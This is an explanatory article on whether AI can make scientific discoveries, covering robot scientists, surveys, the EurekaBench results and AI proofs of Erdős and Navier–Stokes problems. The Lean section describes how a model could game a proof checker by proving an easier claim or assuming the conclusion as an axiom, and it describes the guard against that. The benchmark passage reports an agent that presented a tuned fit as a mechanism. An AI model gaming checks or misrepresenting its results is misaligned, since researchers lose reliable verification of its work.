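# Whether AI can make scientific discoveries outside software, and why AI research may be the first field it transforms

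## What would count as a scientific discovery made by AI?

Scientists have been trying to hand parts of their work to computers since the 1960s. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this to DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. AI has since spread through most of the sciences. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, sped this up after 2022, because a single model can read papers, write code, analyse data and suggest hypotheses in almost any field. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, already counts AI as a significant participant in discovery, while other researchers see it as little more than a useful assistant.

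Several claims in the current debate depend on what counts as a discovery made by AI, and scientists have no agreed standard for that. One claim is that AI has so far produced little important science of its own. Another is that once AI can do research, AI research will change before other fields because its experiments are software. Some people add that this may happen within a few years.

### The steps of research

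Most empirical research goes through the same steps, though rarely in order. Someone chooses a question, forms a hypothesis (a proposed answer that could be wrong), designs and runs a test whose outcome would differ if the hypothesis were false, and interprets the result. Then the same people, or preferably others, repeat the work.

Each step can go wrong on its own. The answer may already be in a journal that nobody consulted. When a measurement contradicts a prediction, the hypothesis may be false, but a contaminated sample, a faulty instrument or a mistake in the analysis could also be the cause, and telling these apart often takes further experiments. Replication comes in degrees. King calls a result repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again with the same method and equipment, and reproducible if it holds after a change of operator, laboratory or instrument. The difference matters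 for machines because a robot can repeat a systematic error very precisely. Two teams used a robot called Eve to test statements from the cancer-biology literature. They found significant evidence of repeatability for 43 statements, but evidence that the result was reproducible or held under other conditions for only 22.

Verification means checking whether a proposed result is true, and its cost and speed differ greatly between fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line once somebody has written it out precisely enough. Checking a claim about yeast takes days of growth in a wet lab, where experiments use physical materials such as cells and chemicals. Checking a claim about patients may take years of trials.

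### Which steps AI systems perform

A specialised predictor makes one kind of prediction. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. People choose the problem, the training data and the measure of success. A chat model can help at almost any step of research, but it responds to requests, and a person carries the work from one step to the next. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by writing and running code, so it can also run tests that take place in software. An AI scientist is a system built on AI models that carries out several steps of research itself, from hypothesis to experiment to written result.

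| Step | Specialised predictor | Chat model | Agent | AI scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | People fix it beforehand | Suggests questions on request | Splits a goal that people set into smaller tasks | Picks narrower questions within a field that people set |
| Forming a hypothesis | Gives predictions that a person may use as hypotheses | Proposes hypotheses on request | Proposes and ranks hypotheses | Proposes hypotheses and revises them after a test |
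| Designing and running a test | No | Drafts a plan for a person to run | Runs tests in software | Runs tests in software, or in a laboratory with robots or human help |
| Reading the result | No | Comments on data that a person supplies | Analyses its own runs | Analyses the result and selects the next test |
| Replication | No | No | Can rerun its own code | Can repeat its own work; an independent check needs other people or equipment |

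Jedlička places assistants and agents on a continuum and observes that people often call the more elaborate agents "AI scientists" or "co-scientists". King reserves the name "AI scientist" for systems that integrate substantial parts of the scientific loop, and an LLM that writes a research paper does not automatically qualify. He also distinguishes AI scientists from self-driving laboratories, in which software selects physical experiments and robots run them within a fixed domain, e.g. to raise the yield of a reaction. Such a laboratory can search very efficiently without a person or machine stating a hypothesis.

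### Adam, the robot scientist

Machine discovery is older than language models. *The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes Adam, an automated laboratory that generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them physically. Adam had a freezer, incubators, robot arms and a computer that ran the reasoning software. Biologists knew that yeast produces certain enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) but not which genes encode them, and Adam's task was to find those genes.

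In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King describes how the robot Adam looked for the yeast gene for an enzyme called 2-aminoadipate transaminase. Nobody had identified the gene. Adam's software searched its database for other organisms in which biologists knew the gene, and found one in the brown rat. It then searched the yeast genome for genes whose proteins resemble the rat's, because similar proteins probably descend from a common ancestor and may have kept its function. It found three, and each became a hypothesis. The robot took from its freezer yeast strains that each lacked one of the three genes, grew them with chemicals involved in the reaction, and measured growth by the light that passed through the cultures. A statistical program then tested whether the differences, which were usually small, fitted the hypothesis. The software also chose the experiments. It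 gave every hypothesis a probability and every experiment a cost (the price of the chemicals), and looked for the cheapest series of experiments that would eliminate all but one hypothesis.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no earlier evidence passed the team's statistical threshold, and the team confirmed the three genes for 2-aminoadipate transaminase with manual experiments. Six others already had strong support in the literature, but Adam's database did not include it. (In Scientific American, King puts the number of known results at seven and adds that one conclusion appeared wrong.) Adam also relied heavily on earlier work by people. Biologists at the University of Cambridge helped build the model of yeast metabolism that Adam reasoned from, and they designed the basic format of the experiments. King and colleagues called the new knowledge modest but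 not trivial.

### Four tests

Whether Adam discovered anything depends on which of four criteria one applies: that the result is true, that it is new, that it matters, and that the AI did the decisive part of the work. King includes all four in a longer list of criteria for judging machine discovery, along with reproducibility, safety and others. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) mainly distinguishes the quality of a result from the autonomy of the system that produced it, and warns that readers easily mistake polished output for a sign of autonomy.

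Truth is the least disputed criterion in principle. To establish it, King asks for an independent experiment, an observation or a proof, and does not accept a review by another language model as a substitute.

Novelty is harder to establish, because nobody has read everything. In January 2026 an OpenAI model produced proofs for several of the questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. One of them, problem 397, turned out to be an exercise from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Experts also disagree about what novelty is, and *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) notes that annotators often differ on whether a research proposal is novel. Citation counts don't resolve the disagreement, because they mix novelty with impact, as *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation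 of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) points out. A result can still count as a discovery if it combines known findings. In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that one body of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to viscous blood, while another reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. No publication had connected the two, and he proposed fish oil as a treatment. King regards such recombination as potentially creative, and asks whether it changed what people could predict, explain or do.

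Whether a result matters is partly a question of taste. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, says that it is not very hard to produce a correct finding by chaining known facts together. It is harder to find an interesting and important one, which researchers judge partly by beauty and by what is in fashion. Solving an open problem doesn't guarantee importance either. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, cautions that a solution may contain no significant new ideas. The Nobel prize sets the highest standard. In Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, says he considers whether a discovery is useful, whether its impact is large, and whether it gives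 other scientists a way to understand more. Most sound work by human scientists would fail these criteria, so they are useful for judging whether AI can do great science, but not whether it can do science at all.

The last requirement is that the AI deserve credit for the discovery. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to researchers behind AlphaFold for building the system, not for a discovery the system made. The Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims for a Nobel-worthy discovery by a machine by 2050, requires the AI to work "fully or highly autonomously". Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher, told Scientific American that this means the system decides which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse. King would assign credit by logging every human intervention and weighting it by importance, so that replacing a bottle of reagent counts for little and supplying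 the key idea counts for a lot. He does not use autonomy to measure a discovery's merit, since a fully independent system may produce only trivial results and a tightly constrained one may still discover something important.

An older objection comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In his account of Adam in Scientific American, King answers with Alan Turing's analogy that teachers do not get all the credit for what their pupils discover. This is a good reply to the claim that a programmed machine can never discover anything, but it doesn't settle how to divide the credit in a given case.

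Mathematicians already apply some of these tests separately. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports counts, as of 30 June 2026, from a public wiki that tracks AI work on Erdős's problems. For 57 problems, people had contributed little and nobody had found comparable earlier work. For another 24, people had also contributed little, but comparable literature was found afterwards. For 116, the human contribution was significant. The wiki's categories do not cover importance, but Google DeepMind (2026) proposes classifying AI-assisted mathematics by both its significance and the AI's share of the work.

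### Why people who agree on the facts disagree on the verdict

In a hypothetical case, a plant pathologist wants to know whether any existing medicine could slow a fungus that attacks wheat. She gives an AI system a list of forty drugs she thinks are worth considering. The system picks a blood-pressure drug, explains which of the fungus's enzymes it should block, and plans the experiment. A technician runs the experiment and finds that the drug blocks the enzyme and the fungus grows 15 per cent more slowly. A second laboratory gets the same result. A librarian then finds a 1994 doctoral thesis whose author had seen the drug slow the same fungus but did not know why. The dose would also cost a farmer more than the crop is worth.

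Nobody doubts that the result is true, and the explanation is new even though the effect was already known. The finding is worthless to the farmer, but a biochemist who learns from it that an enzyme is vulnerable may build on it for years. The AI did the decisive part if that was picking one drug out of forty and explaining how it works, but not if it was drawing up the list. One colleague will call this a discovery by AI and another will call it the work of a good assistant, and no further experiment on the fungus could settle their disagreement.

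Disputes over whether AI has made a discovery can concern both novelty and credit. Google's Co-Scientist, a system of several agents that proposes biomedical hypotheses, suggested a pathway to target in a form of leukaemia. According to Jedlička, Derek Lowe, who writes a blog for the journal *Science*, objected that other researchers had already investigated the pathway and that people had contributed more to the work than the published paper acknowledged.

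A RAND commentary predicted that arguments over whether AI has made a discovery would last for years. It was responding to Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who claimed in April 2025 that top scientists credited the company's newest models with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". The commentary argued that "useful" and even "novel" are fuzzy words in practice. Researchers pass ideas back and forth with a model, and afterwards it is difficult to establish how much of the credit belongs to the model. Some experts will call a result groundbreaking while others call it obvious, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. The commentary argued that a computation would be less convincing than a new concept like natural selection, which people can grasp once they hear it in words and can then extend.

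The commentary's doubt that an indisputable case would come soon quickly became outdated. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing geometry problem posed by Erdős. Jedlička reports that the mathematicians who examined the solution found unexpected connections in it between elementary geometry and algebraic number theory. RAND had named pure mathematics as the most likely field for a breakthrough, because an AI could both propose a theorem and prove it. The doubts about credit and importance apply more strongly in fields where people run the experiments and a proof cannot settle whether a claim is true.

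### AI research

AI research is the research and engineering that produce better AI models, including work on code, data, training experiments and evaluation. In a typical experiment, a researcher changes one thing, such as the training data, model design or training method, and then trains or runs the changed model. The researcher then compares its measurements, such as test scores or computing power used, with those of the unchanged version.

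An agent can carry out this loop itself. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, describes a setting in which a person provides an idea and a rough plan, and the agent writes the code, runs the evaluations, and records and analyses the results. The person still has to check that the results are correct and original, and decide which are worth publishing.

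Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, means AI helping to make better AI. Some authors reserve the term for cases with no human involvement. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an openly released model for mathematics and search, includes a scale of autonomy that places the two senses at different points. At the fourth level, AI plans, runs and repeats work within objectives that people define. At the fifth, it also identifies the research objectives and coordinates the stages of development without routine human direction. A company can therefore report recursive self-improvement in the broad sense while its staff still choose every research goal.

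## Why do many scientists say AI has not yet produced much real science?

Sceptics have made this claim in several forms since 2023. Some say language models have discovered nothing, and others say only that the models have discovered nothing that changes a field. Some researchers accept that AI has produced real results but doubt that it can choose its own problems or explain what it finds. These claims need different evidence, and newer models have made some of them outdated.

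### From Patel's question to Weil's remark

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, why models that had memorised almost all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice two things that cause the same symptom and see a cure. Don Swanson did roughly this in 1986 with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought the models already knew a lot of what a biologist needs, but were not yet skilled enough to put it together.

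In 2025, Cole Wyeth turned the question into a challenge by claiming that language models had made no important novel connection. One counterexample would refute this, but it is hard to agree on which connections are important. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to the essayist Gwern, who had also taken up Patel's question, thought it unlikely that the models had had no insights at all. The commenter suggested asking whether any method gets a model to produce and recognise scientific insights by itself at least as often as human scientists do, and readily agreed that none had so far. This question is easier to test because it compares rates.

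The third version comes from inside an AI company. In January 2026 Kevin Weil, who then led OpenAI's science team, told MIT Technology Review "I don't think models are there yet". Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026) presented this as an admission that the models could not produce novel discoveries. A reader then posted the surrounding passage, in which Weil was talking about a "game-changing" discovery, a much higher bar. Weil said his team wanted to accelerate science and that this did not require reimagining a whole field. In the same interview, according to The Decoder, he predicted that 2026 would be for science what 2025 had been for software engineering.

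Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at Berkeley who has used language models since the first ChatGPT, was more critical in the same article. He said that the models mainly seemed to combine existing results, sometimes incorrectly, and rarely produced new approaches.

### Models that stop learning

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, offers two answers to Patel. A model normally stops learning when its training ends, so it does not learn from later failures. Gwern knows of no one who produced major new ideas while unable to form new memories. People also keep thinking when they are not working on a problem, and get ideas in the shower or on a walk, whereas a model runs only when someone gives it a task.

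Gwern proposes a program that would imitate this. It would pick two stored facts at random, ask a model for a connection between them, and have a second model score the result. The program would add good connections to the store, where they could be picked for later pairs. Nearly all pairs produce nothing useful, so Gwern guesses that the method could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, and few customers would pay that for an occasional insight. He doesn't report testing the idea. The method also depends on the second model recognising a good connection, and there is now some evidence on how well models do that.

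### The pull towards consensus

A language model first learns to predict text, which on scientific subjects is mostly scientists' published work. Developers then adjust the model towards answers that human raters prefer, a step called preference optimisation. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that both steps favour what scientists in a field already believe. The most likely continuation of a scientific text is usually a conventional one, and raters tend to reward answers that look familiar.

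Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with a five-fold symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. He had found a new kind of ordered solid, the quasicrystal, and received a Nobel prize 29 years later. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation because it contradicted the literature. But Shechtman's colleagues were also hostile to it for years, so the case is weak evidence of a difference between people and machines.

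They also gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 papers, half in materials science and half in biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were (identical meanings would score 1). On the materials papers, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.72, and answers from different companies' models 0.64. On the biology papers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Using another measure, they estimated that ten materials hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6.

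A laboratory that consults several AI systems therefore gets less variety than it might expect. The cause is less certain. Bisht and colleagues claim only that the result is consistent with an effect of preference optimisation. All 12 models were given the same paper, and scientists who had just read it might also think alike.

Human scientists follow fashion too, but Bisht and colleagues argue that AI should be compared with science as a whole, where rivals repeat each other's experiments and criticise each other's conclusions. A second model that shares the first one's tendencies is a poor substitute for a rival. The effect should not be permanent, since developers could train models to keep a wider range of answers, and they cite methods that attempt this.

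### What 6,749 scientists thought of AI's ideas

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge AI's ideas about the scientists' own research. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, all from after 2023. They left out arXiv, the best-known preprint site, because AI companies train heavily on its papers.

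For each paper, an OpenAI model extracted the scientific puzzle, the background and the authors' hypotheses. The team removed passages that revealed the authors' answer, then gave only the puzzle and the background to 26 language models and asked them for hypotheses. Nineteen were ordinary chat models and five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The other two were "deep research" agents that can search the web.

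The team invited the papers' authors to take part and sent each one five AI hypotheses that differed as much as possible. After passing a test on what the rating criteria meant, the authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on how novel it was, how feasible it was to test, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to adopt it. The team discarded careless responses, which left 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, or about one scientist for every 18 papers. Those who answered resembled those who did not in age, productivity, citations and earlier use of AI, but they could still differ in their opinion of AI.

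On average the ideas scored near the middle of the scale in every field. Social scientists gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reproduce the typical view has little to imitate in fields where scholars disagree about basic interpretations.

The scientists' taste was fairly conservative. When a scientist rated one idea a point higher than another for its probability of being true, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher. An extra point for novelty added only 0.12 points. Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, even though they found them less novel. A model can therefore please these scientists by proposing ideas close to what they already think, so part of the pull towards consensus comes from scientists themselves.

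Bao and colleagues also describe senior social scientists as the harshest critics, but the effect is small. The most cited social scientists were about half a point less willing, on the nine-point scale, to adopt an idea than the least cited. Across all fields, seniority made no significant difference to how people rated an idea's quality.

The title's claim that AI cannot "diverge" fits the chat models better than the reasoning models. The chat models produced very similar hypotheses for the same paper, while the reasoning models' hypotheses differed from those of the chat models, the human authors and each other. The team could not draw a robust conclusion about whether people or reasoning models cover a wider range of ideas. These results are more encouraging than those of Bisht and colleagues, but the two teams set different tasks. Bisht and colleagues also showed their models the whole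 paper, which may have made their answers more similar.

A null hypothesis states that there is no effect or no difference, e.g. that a drug does not change how fast a tumour grows. Human authors rarely proposed one, and every model in the survey did so even less often, including the agents with web access. Null hypotheses matter because researchers who never propose them will keep returning to ideas that somebody should have ruled out.

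Bao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling, but it rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They attribute the rise to language models. The timing fits, and the rise was stronger in medicine, where researchers use AI more, but the comparison can't rule out that other changes in publishing after 2022 caused it.

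Bao and colleagues' tests of AI judges bear on Gwern's proposal. Three models rated the ideas with the same instructions as the scientists, but their scores never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models rated nearly every idea somewhat above the middle of the scale. They did better when choosing between two ideas. An OpenAI research agent chose the idea that the scientist had found more novel 61 per cent of the time, although rewording the question could change its answers. In a separate dataset, peer reviewers of conference papers also agreed with each other about 61 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and it reached 69 per cent on novelty in biology, so scientific taste, or at least its current form, can partly be learned from examples.

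The survey has two limits as evidence for the sceptical claim. The scientists did not rate other scientists' ideas alongside the AI's, so a middling score cannot show that the AI's ideas are worse than a colleague's would be. Nobody tested the hypotheses either, so the scientists' estimates that some are probably true remain informed opinion, and experts have disliked many good ideas at first.

### What laboratories do not write down

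Bao and colleagues attribute the shortage of null hypotheses to what scientists publish. Journals prefer positive findings, so many negative results go unpublished, and models learn from a literature in which most things seem to work. Bisht and colleagues make the same argument about failures in general, and add that models also lack the practical knowledge people acquire in the lab. Their example is the search for solid electrolytes, which would replace the liquid that ions move through in a battery. An experienced chemist may know that a published recipe tends to leave an impurity, or that several groups tried a promising family of materials and gave up without reporting it. A model trained on every paper on the subject would still lack this information.

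Some evidence suggests that these records are valuable. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model partly on unpublished records of failed attempts to make crystals. The model then chose conditions for new reactions more successfully than experienced chemists did. Bisht and colleagues also cite Ding and Li, who found that language models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have led them to drop a hypothesis.

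Larger models trained on the same papers would not solve this, because the missing information is not in the papers. The Raccuglia study suggests a remedy, which is to collect the failures recorded in laboratory notebooks. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which AI systems would enter each hypothesis before testing it, so that the failures remain on record. They also suggest annotated videos of laboratory work and training in scientific simulators. Collecting such records would take years and depend on scientists who currently gain little by reporting failures.

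AI research is partly an exception, because an agent that runs experiments in software can record every failed run automatically. But people may still not record why they found a result suspicious.

### Who chooses the problem

Bisht and colleagues say that AI draws science towards problems that are easy to measure. They call this the McNamara fallacy, after the American defence secretary during the Vietnam War. An institution commits it when it measures what it can, ignores the rest, and eventually behaves as if the rest did not exist. Machine learning needs a number to optimise and usually a lot of data, so researchers who want to use it look for problems that have both. A program can design new materials for whichever property people specify, but it does not work out whether batteries are currently held back by the electrolyte's conductivity or by the difficulty of manufacturing it.

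The main evidence comes from Hao and colleagues, who analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent reduction in the range of topics that scientists collectively studied. This narrowing is modest, and it concerns the choices of people who have AI tools, not how well an AI system would choose topics if it were free to do so.

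Bisht and colleagues accept that AlphaFold was a great success, but point out that people had stated the problem decades before it was built and had agreed on how to recognise a solution. This is a good argument against calling such a system an autonomous scientist, although many human scientists also work on questions that a supervisor or funding agency chose.

### Accurate predictions without understanding

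Another explanation is that AI learns to predict observations without learning what produces them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict very accurately where a planet would go next. They then trained it further to give the force acting on a planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, which would have been correct, and differed from one set of solar systems to another. The model seemed to have learned many local rules of thumb for predicting orbits instead of the single law behind them. The study shows that good prediction can occur without understanding, but the model was small and its training set was narrow, so the result doesn't establish that every AI system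 has this weakness.

In *EurekaBench* (October 2026), Geng, Wu and colleagues tested some of the strongest current agents for the same weakness. They distinguish between an answer that fits the data and an insight, meaning an explanation that also helps people understand related cases. In one of their examples, physicists notice that different models of the same fusion reactor predict different amounts of power. The physicists trace the difference to turbulence, which changes the temperature and density of the fuel, and this helps them work out what to expect in a larger reactor. A program could predict the first reactor's power output correctly without helping them understand the larger one.

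The benchmark has 26 tasks, written with specialists in neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics, computer science, geophysics and chemistry. Human scientists have partly solved all the problems. Each task starts with observations that challenge existing understanding. The agent can run experiments in software, mostly simulations, and gets up to four hours and 1,000 attempts on one powerful chip. It can search the web, except for the research behind the task. It submits a written explanation, a program that makes predictions and a log of its experiments.

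The scoring has three parts. AI judges first check whether the explanation respects basic assumptions that an expert in the field would take for granted. The program's predictions then receive a score between 0 and 1 on each measure of accuracy. Finally, the judges go through 306 yes-or-no questions about insights and give a point for each insight they can derive from the explanation. They may run further experiments to do this but may not change the explanation. Geng and colleagues add the points for prediction and insight and divide by the maximum, but an explanation that violates any basic assumption gets zero. In a hypothetical task with one measure of accuracy and nine questions, an agent that scores 0.8 for prediction and supports three insights would get 3.8 out of 10.

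| | Combined score (%) | Predictive accuracy (%) | Insights (%) | Tasks failed on basic assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.8 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 15 of 26 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 28.7 | 47.4 | 29.4 | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3 | 42.9 | 36.2 | 15 of 26 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 19.4 | 41.9 | 25.9 | 17 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.4 | 42.7 | 26.9 | 16 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.6 | 29.9 | 24.4 | 15 of 26 |
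| Kimi K3 | 12.9 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 16 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 63.7 | 48.8 | 69.7 | 0 of 26 |

The best agents almost match people at prediction but are far behind on insights. The experiments ran on computers, so slow or clumsy lab work can't explain the gap.

Specialists who read the logs of the two best agents on some of the tasks found several bad habits. In a task about how a worm forages, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between nerve cells until the output matched the target, then presented the result as a mechanism. In a fusion task, Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that an effect might be a numerical artefact but did not run the simple test that would have settled it. The agents sometimes made sensible choices, such as rejecting explanations that the evidence contradicted. The fusion specialist compared Fable's work to that of a master's student. Ríos-García and colleagues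 found similar bad habits in more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 per cent of cases.

The size of the gap in *EurekaBench* is open to dispute, however. Geng and colleagues drew many of the insight questions from human scientists' existing findings, which favours the human explanations, and an agent gets no credit for an insight that is not on the list. The human scores also reflect a research field's accumulated progress, while an agent had four hours. Other features favour the agents. The specialists thought that some of the AI judges' marks were too generous. When the judges could no longer run experiments, Fable's insight score fell from 42.4 to 22.7 per cent, so the judges had supplied almost half of the credited insights by working out consequences that the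 agent had not.

Some of the gap may come from what the agents were trying to do. When Geng and colleagues repeated two tasks with Fable and stressed that a good explanation should be useful for future research, the contribution of insights to its combined score rose by 10 percentage points on one task and about 8 on the other. When they gave it the list of questions, the contribution rose by 32.5 and 15.8 points. Agents can therefore find more of these insights when they know what to look for, but a scientist who faces a puzzling observation has no such list.

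### Which versions of the claim still hold

Patel's and Wyeth's versions described the models of their time and are no longer true as stated. One counterexample is the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) reports an earlier one, from only weeks after Weil's interview, in which GPT-5.2 proposed a new particle physics formula for a quantity that physicists had long assumed to be zero, and another OpenAI model proved it. Weil's remark was explicitly about the models of January 2026. Bao and colleagues' survey is also partly out of date, since none of its 26 models is newer than 2025 and most did not reason before answering.

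The argument about unpublished failures and bench skills applies to newer models as well as older ones. It should hold until someone collects the missing records or lets AI systems gather their own in the laboratory. It applies mainly to the experimental sciences, and Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics because a proof checker can report an error within seconds. The argument about choosing problems should also hold as long as people set the goals, although having people set them limits the credit an AI deserves more than its ability to make discoveries.

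It is less clear whether the lack of insight will persist. Bisht and colleagues believe that scale and better software around the models will not be enough to fix it. Yet they cite Ríos-García and colleagues' finding that the underlying model accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in agents' success, and the surrounding software for only 1.5 per cent. That is a reason to expect better models to help. The *EurekaBench* results are mixed. The insight score rose from 26.9 to 42.4 per cent between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.1, but by only 3.5 points between GPT 5.6 Sol and GPT 6 Astra, where predictive accuracy improved more.

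## What has AI discovered where no laboratory is needed?

The best counterexamples to the sceptical claim come from mathematics. Within six months of the unit distance disproof in May 2026, AI systems had produced or helped produce solutions to much more famous problems. Two of these are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, chose in 2000. The institute offers $1 million for each solution, and mathematicians had solved only one of the problems before September 2026.

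Theoretical physics doesn't need a laboratory either until somebody tests its predictions, but experts dispute AI's results there much more. One likely reason is that physicists have nothing like a proof checker for a new theory.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that other experts can fill in. Lean is a programming language in which the author has to spell out every step so a computer can check it. An AI model can use Lean to check its own proofs. As a simple example, suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

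1. Someone writes the claim in Lean, using a precise definition. Here, a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself.
2. The model proposes a proof. It writes the two even numbers as r + r and s + s, and then has to name a whole number that gives their sum when added to itself. It proposes r + s.
3. Lean checks whether (r + r) + (s + s) equals (r + s) + (r + s) under the rules of arithmetic. It does, so the step passes. If the model had proposed r × s, Lean would have returned an error, and the model could have used the message to try something else.
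4. Once every step passes, a small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof against Lean's axioms (its basic assumptions) and rules of inference.

A model could cheat by proving an easier claim or by adding the conclusion as an axiom. The *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark guards against this with a second program, Comparator, which holds a trusted copy of the claim. Comparator rejects a submission that proves a different statement or uses an axiom that isn't on the permitted list.

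Lean can't check whether the claim in step 1 means what mathematicians intended, so a person still has to. Translating a proof into Lean, which is called formalising it, can also be an enormous job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance disproof, which took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because it also had to prove an advanced theorem that the 18 pages cited but Lean's library lacked.

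### Easy and hard Erdős problems

In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a system combining language models with Lean had solved nine open Erdős problems by itself. Two of them had been open for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). Because the system used Lean, the proofs are unlikely to contain a mistake. But a problem's age is poor evidence of its difficulty, because Erdős posed many hundreds of problems and some never attracted much attention. Many of those eventually took only modest effort to solve.

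Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, therefore asked Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, to choose the best ones. From the 652 that were unsolved in August 2026, he picked 68 whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He roughly estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. One was the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to disprove the conjecture, told eWeek (*OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*) that the result impressed him.

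Epoch gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had Lean, other mathematical software and a library of older papers, but no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. The other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved five in total. It repeated some of these results reliably, solving one problem in all six attempts, but it solved two others only once in three tries.

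Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but Epoch spent more than $220,000 in total because 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed. These failures took up hardly any of a mathematician's time. Without a checker, someone would have had to read each plausible-looking proof to find out that it was wrong.

Epoch AI concluded in September that such breakthroughs were real but still fairly uncommon, an assessment that was soon outdated. By 29 October, *FrontierMath Erdős* listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release.

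### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that this can happen.

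According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. OpenAI then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and after 88 hours they had a proof. The proof describes a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while the fluid's total energy stays finite. Another model formalised the result in 17 hours.

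Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, thought it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". Such a proof is valuable partly for its methods, because knowing that the equations can break down does not in itself give mathematicians new tools. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said a deeper understanding of the equations would probably give them tools for complicated flows, and eventually better models of turbulence.

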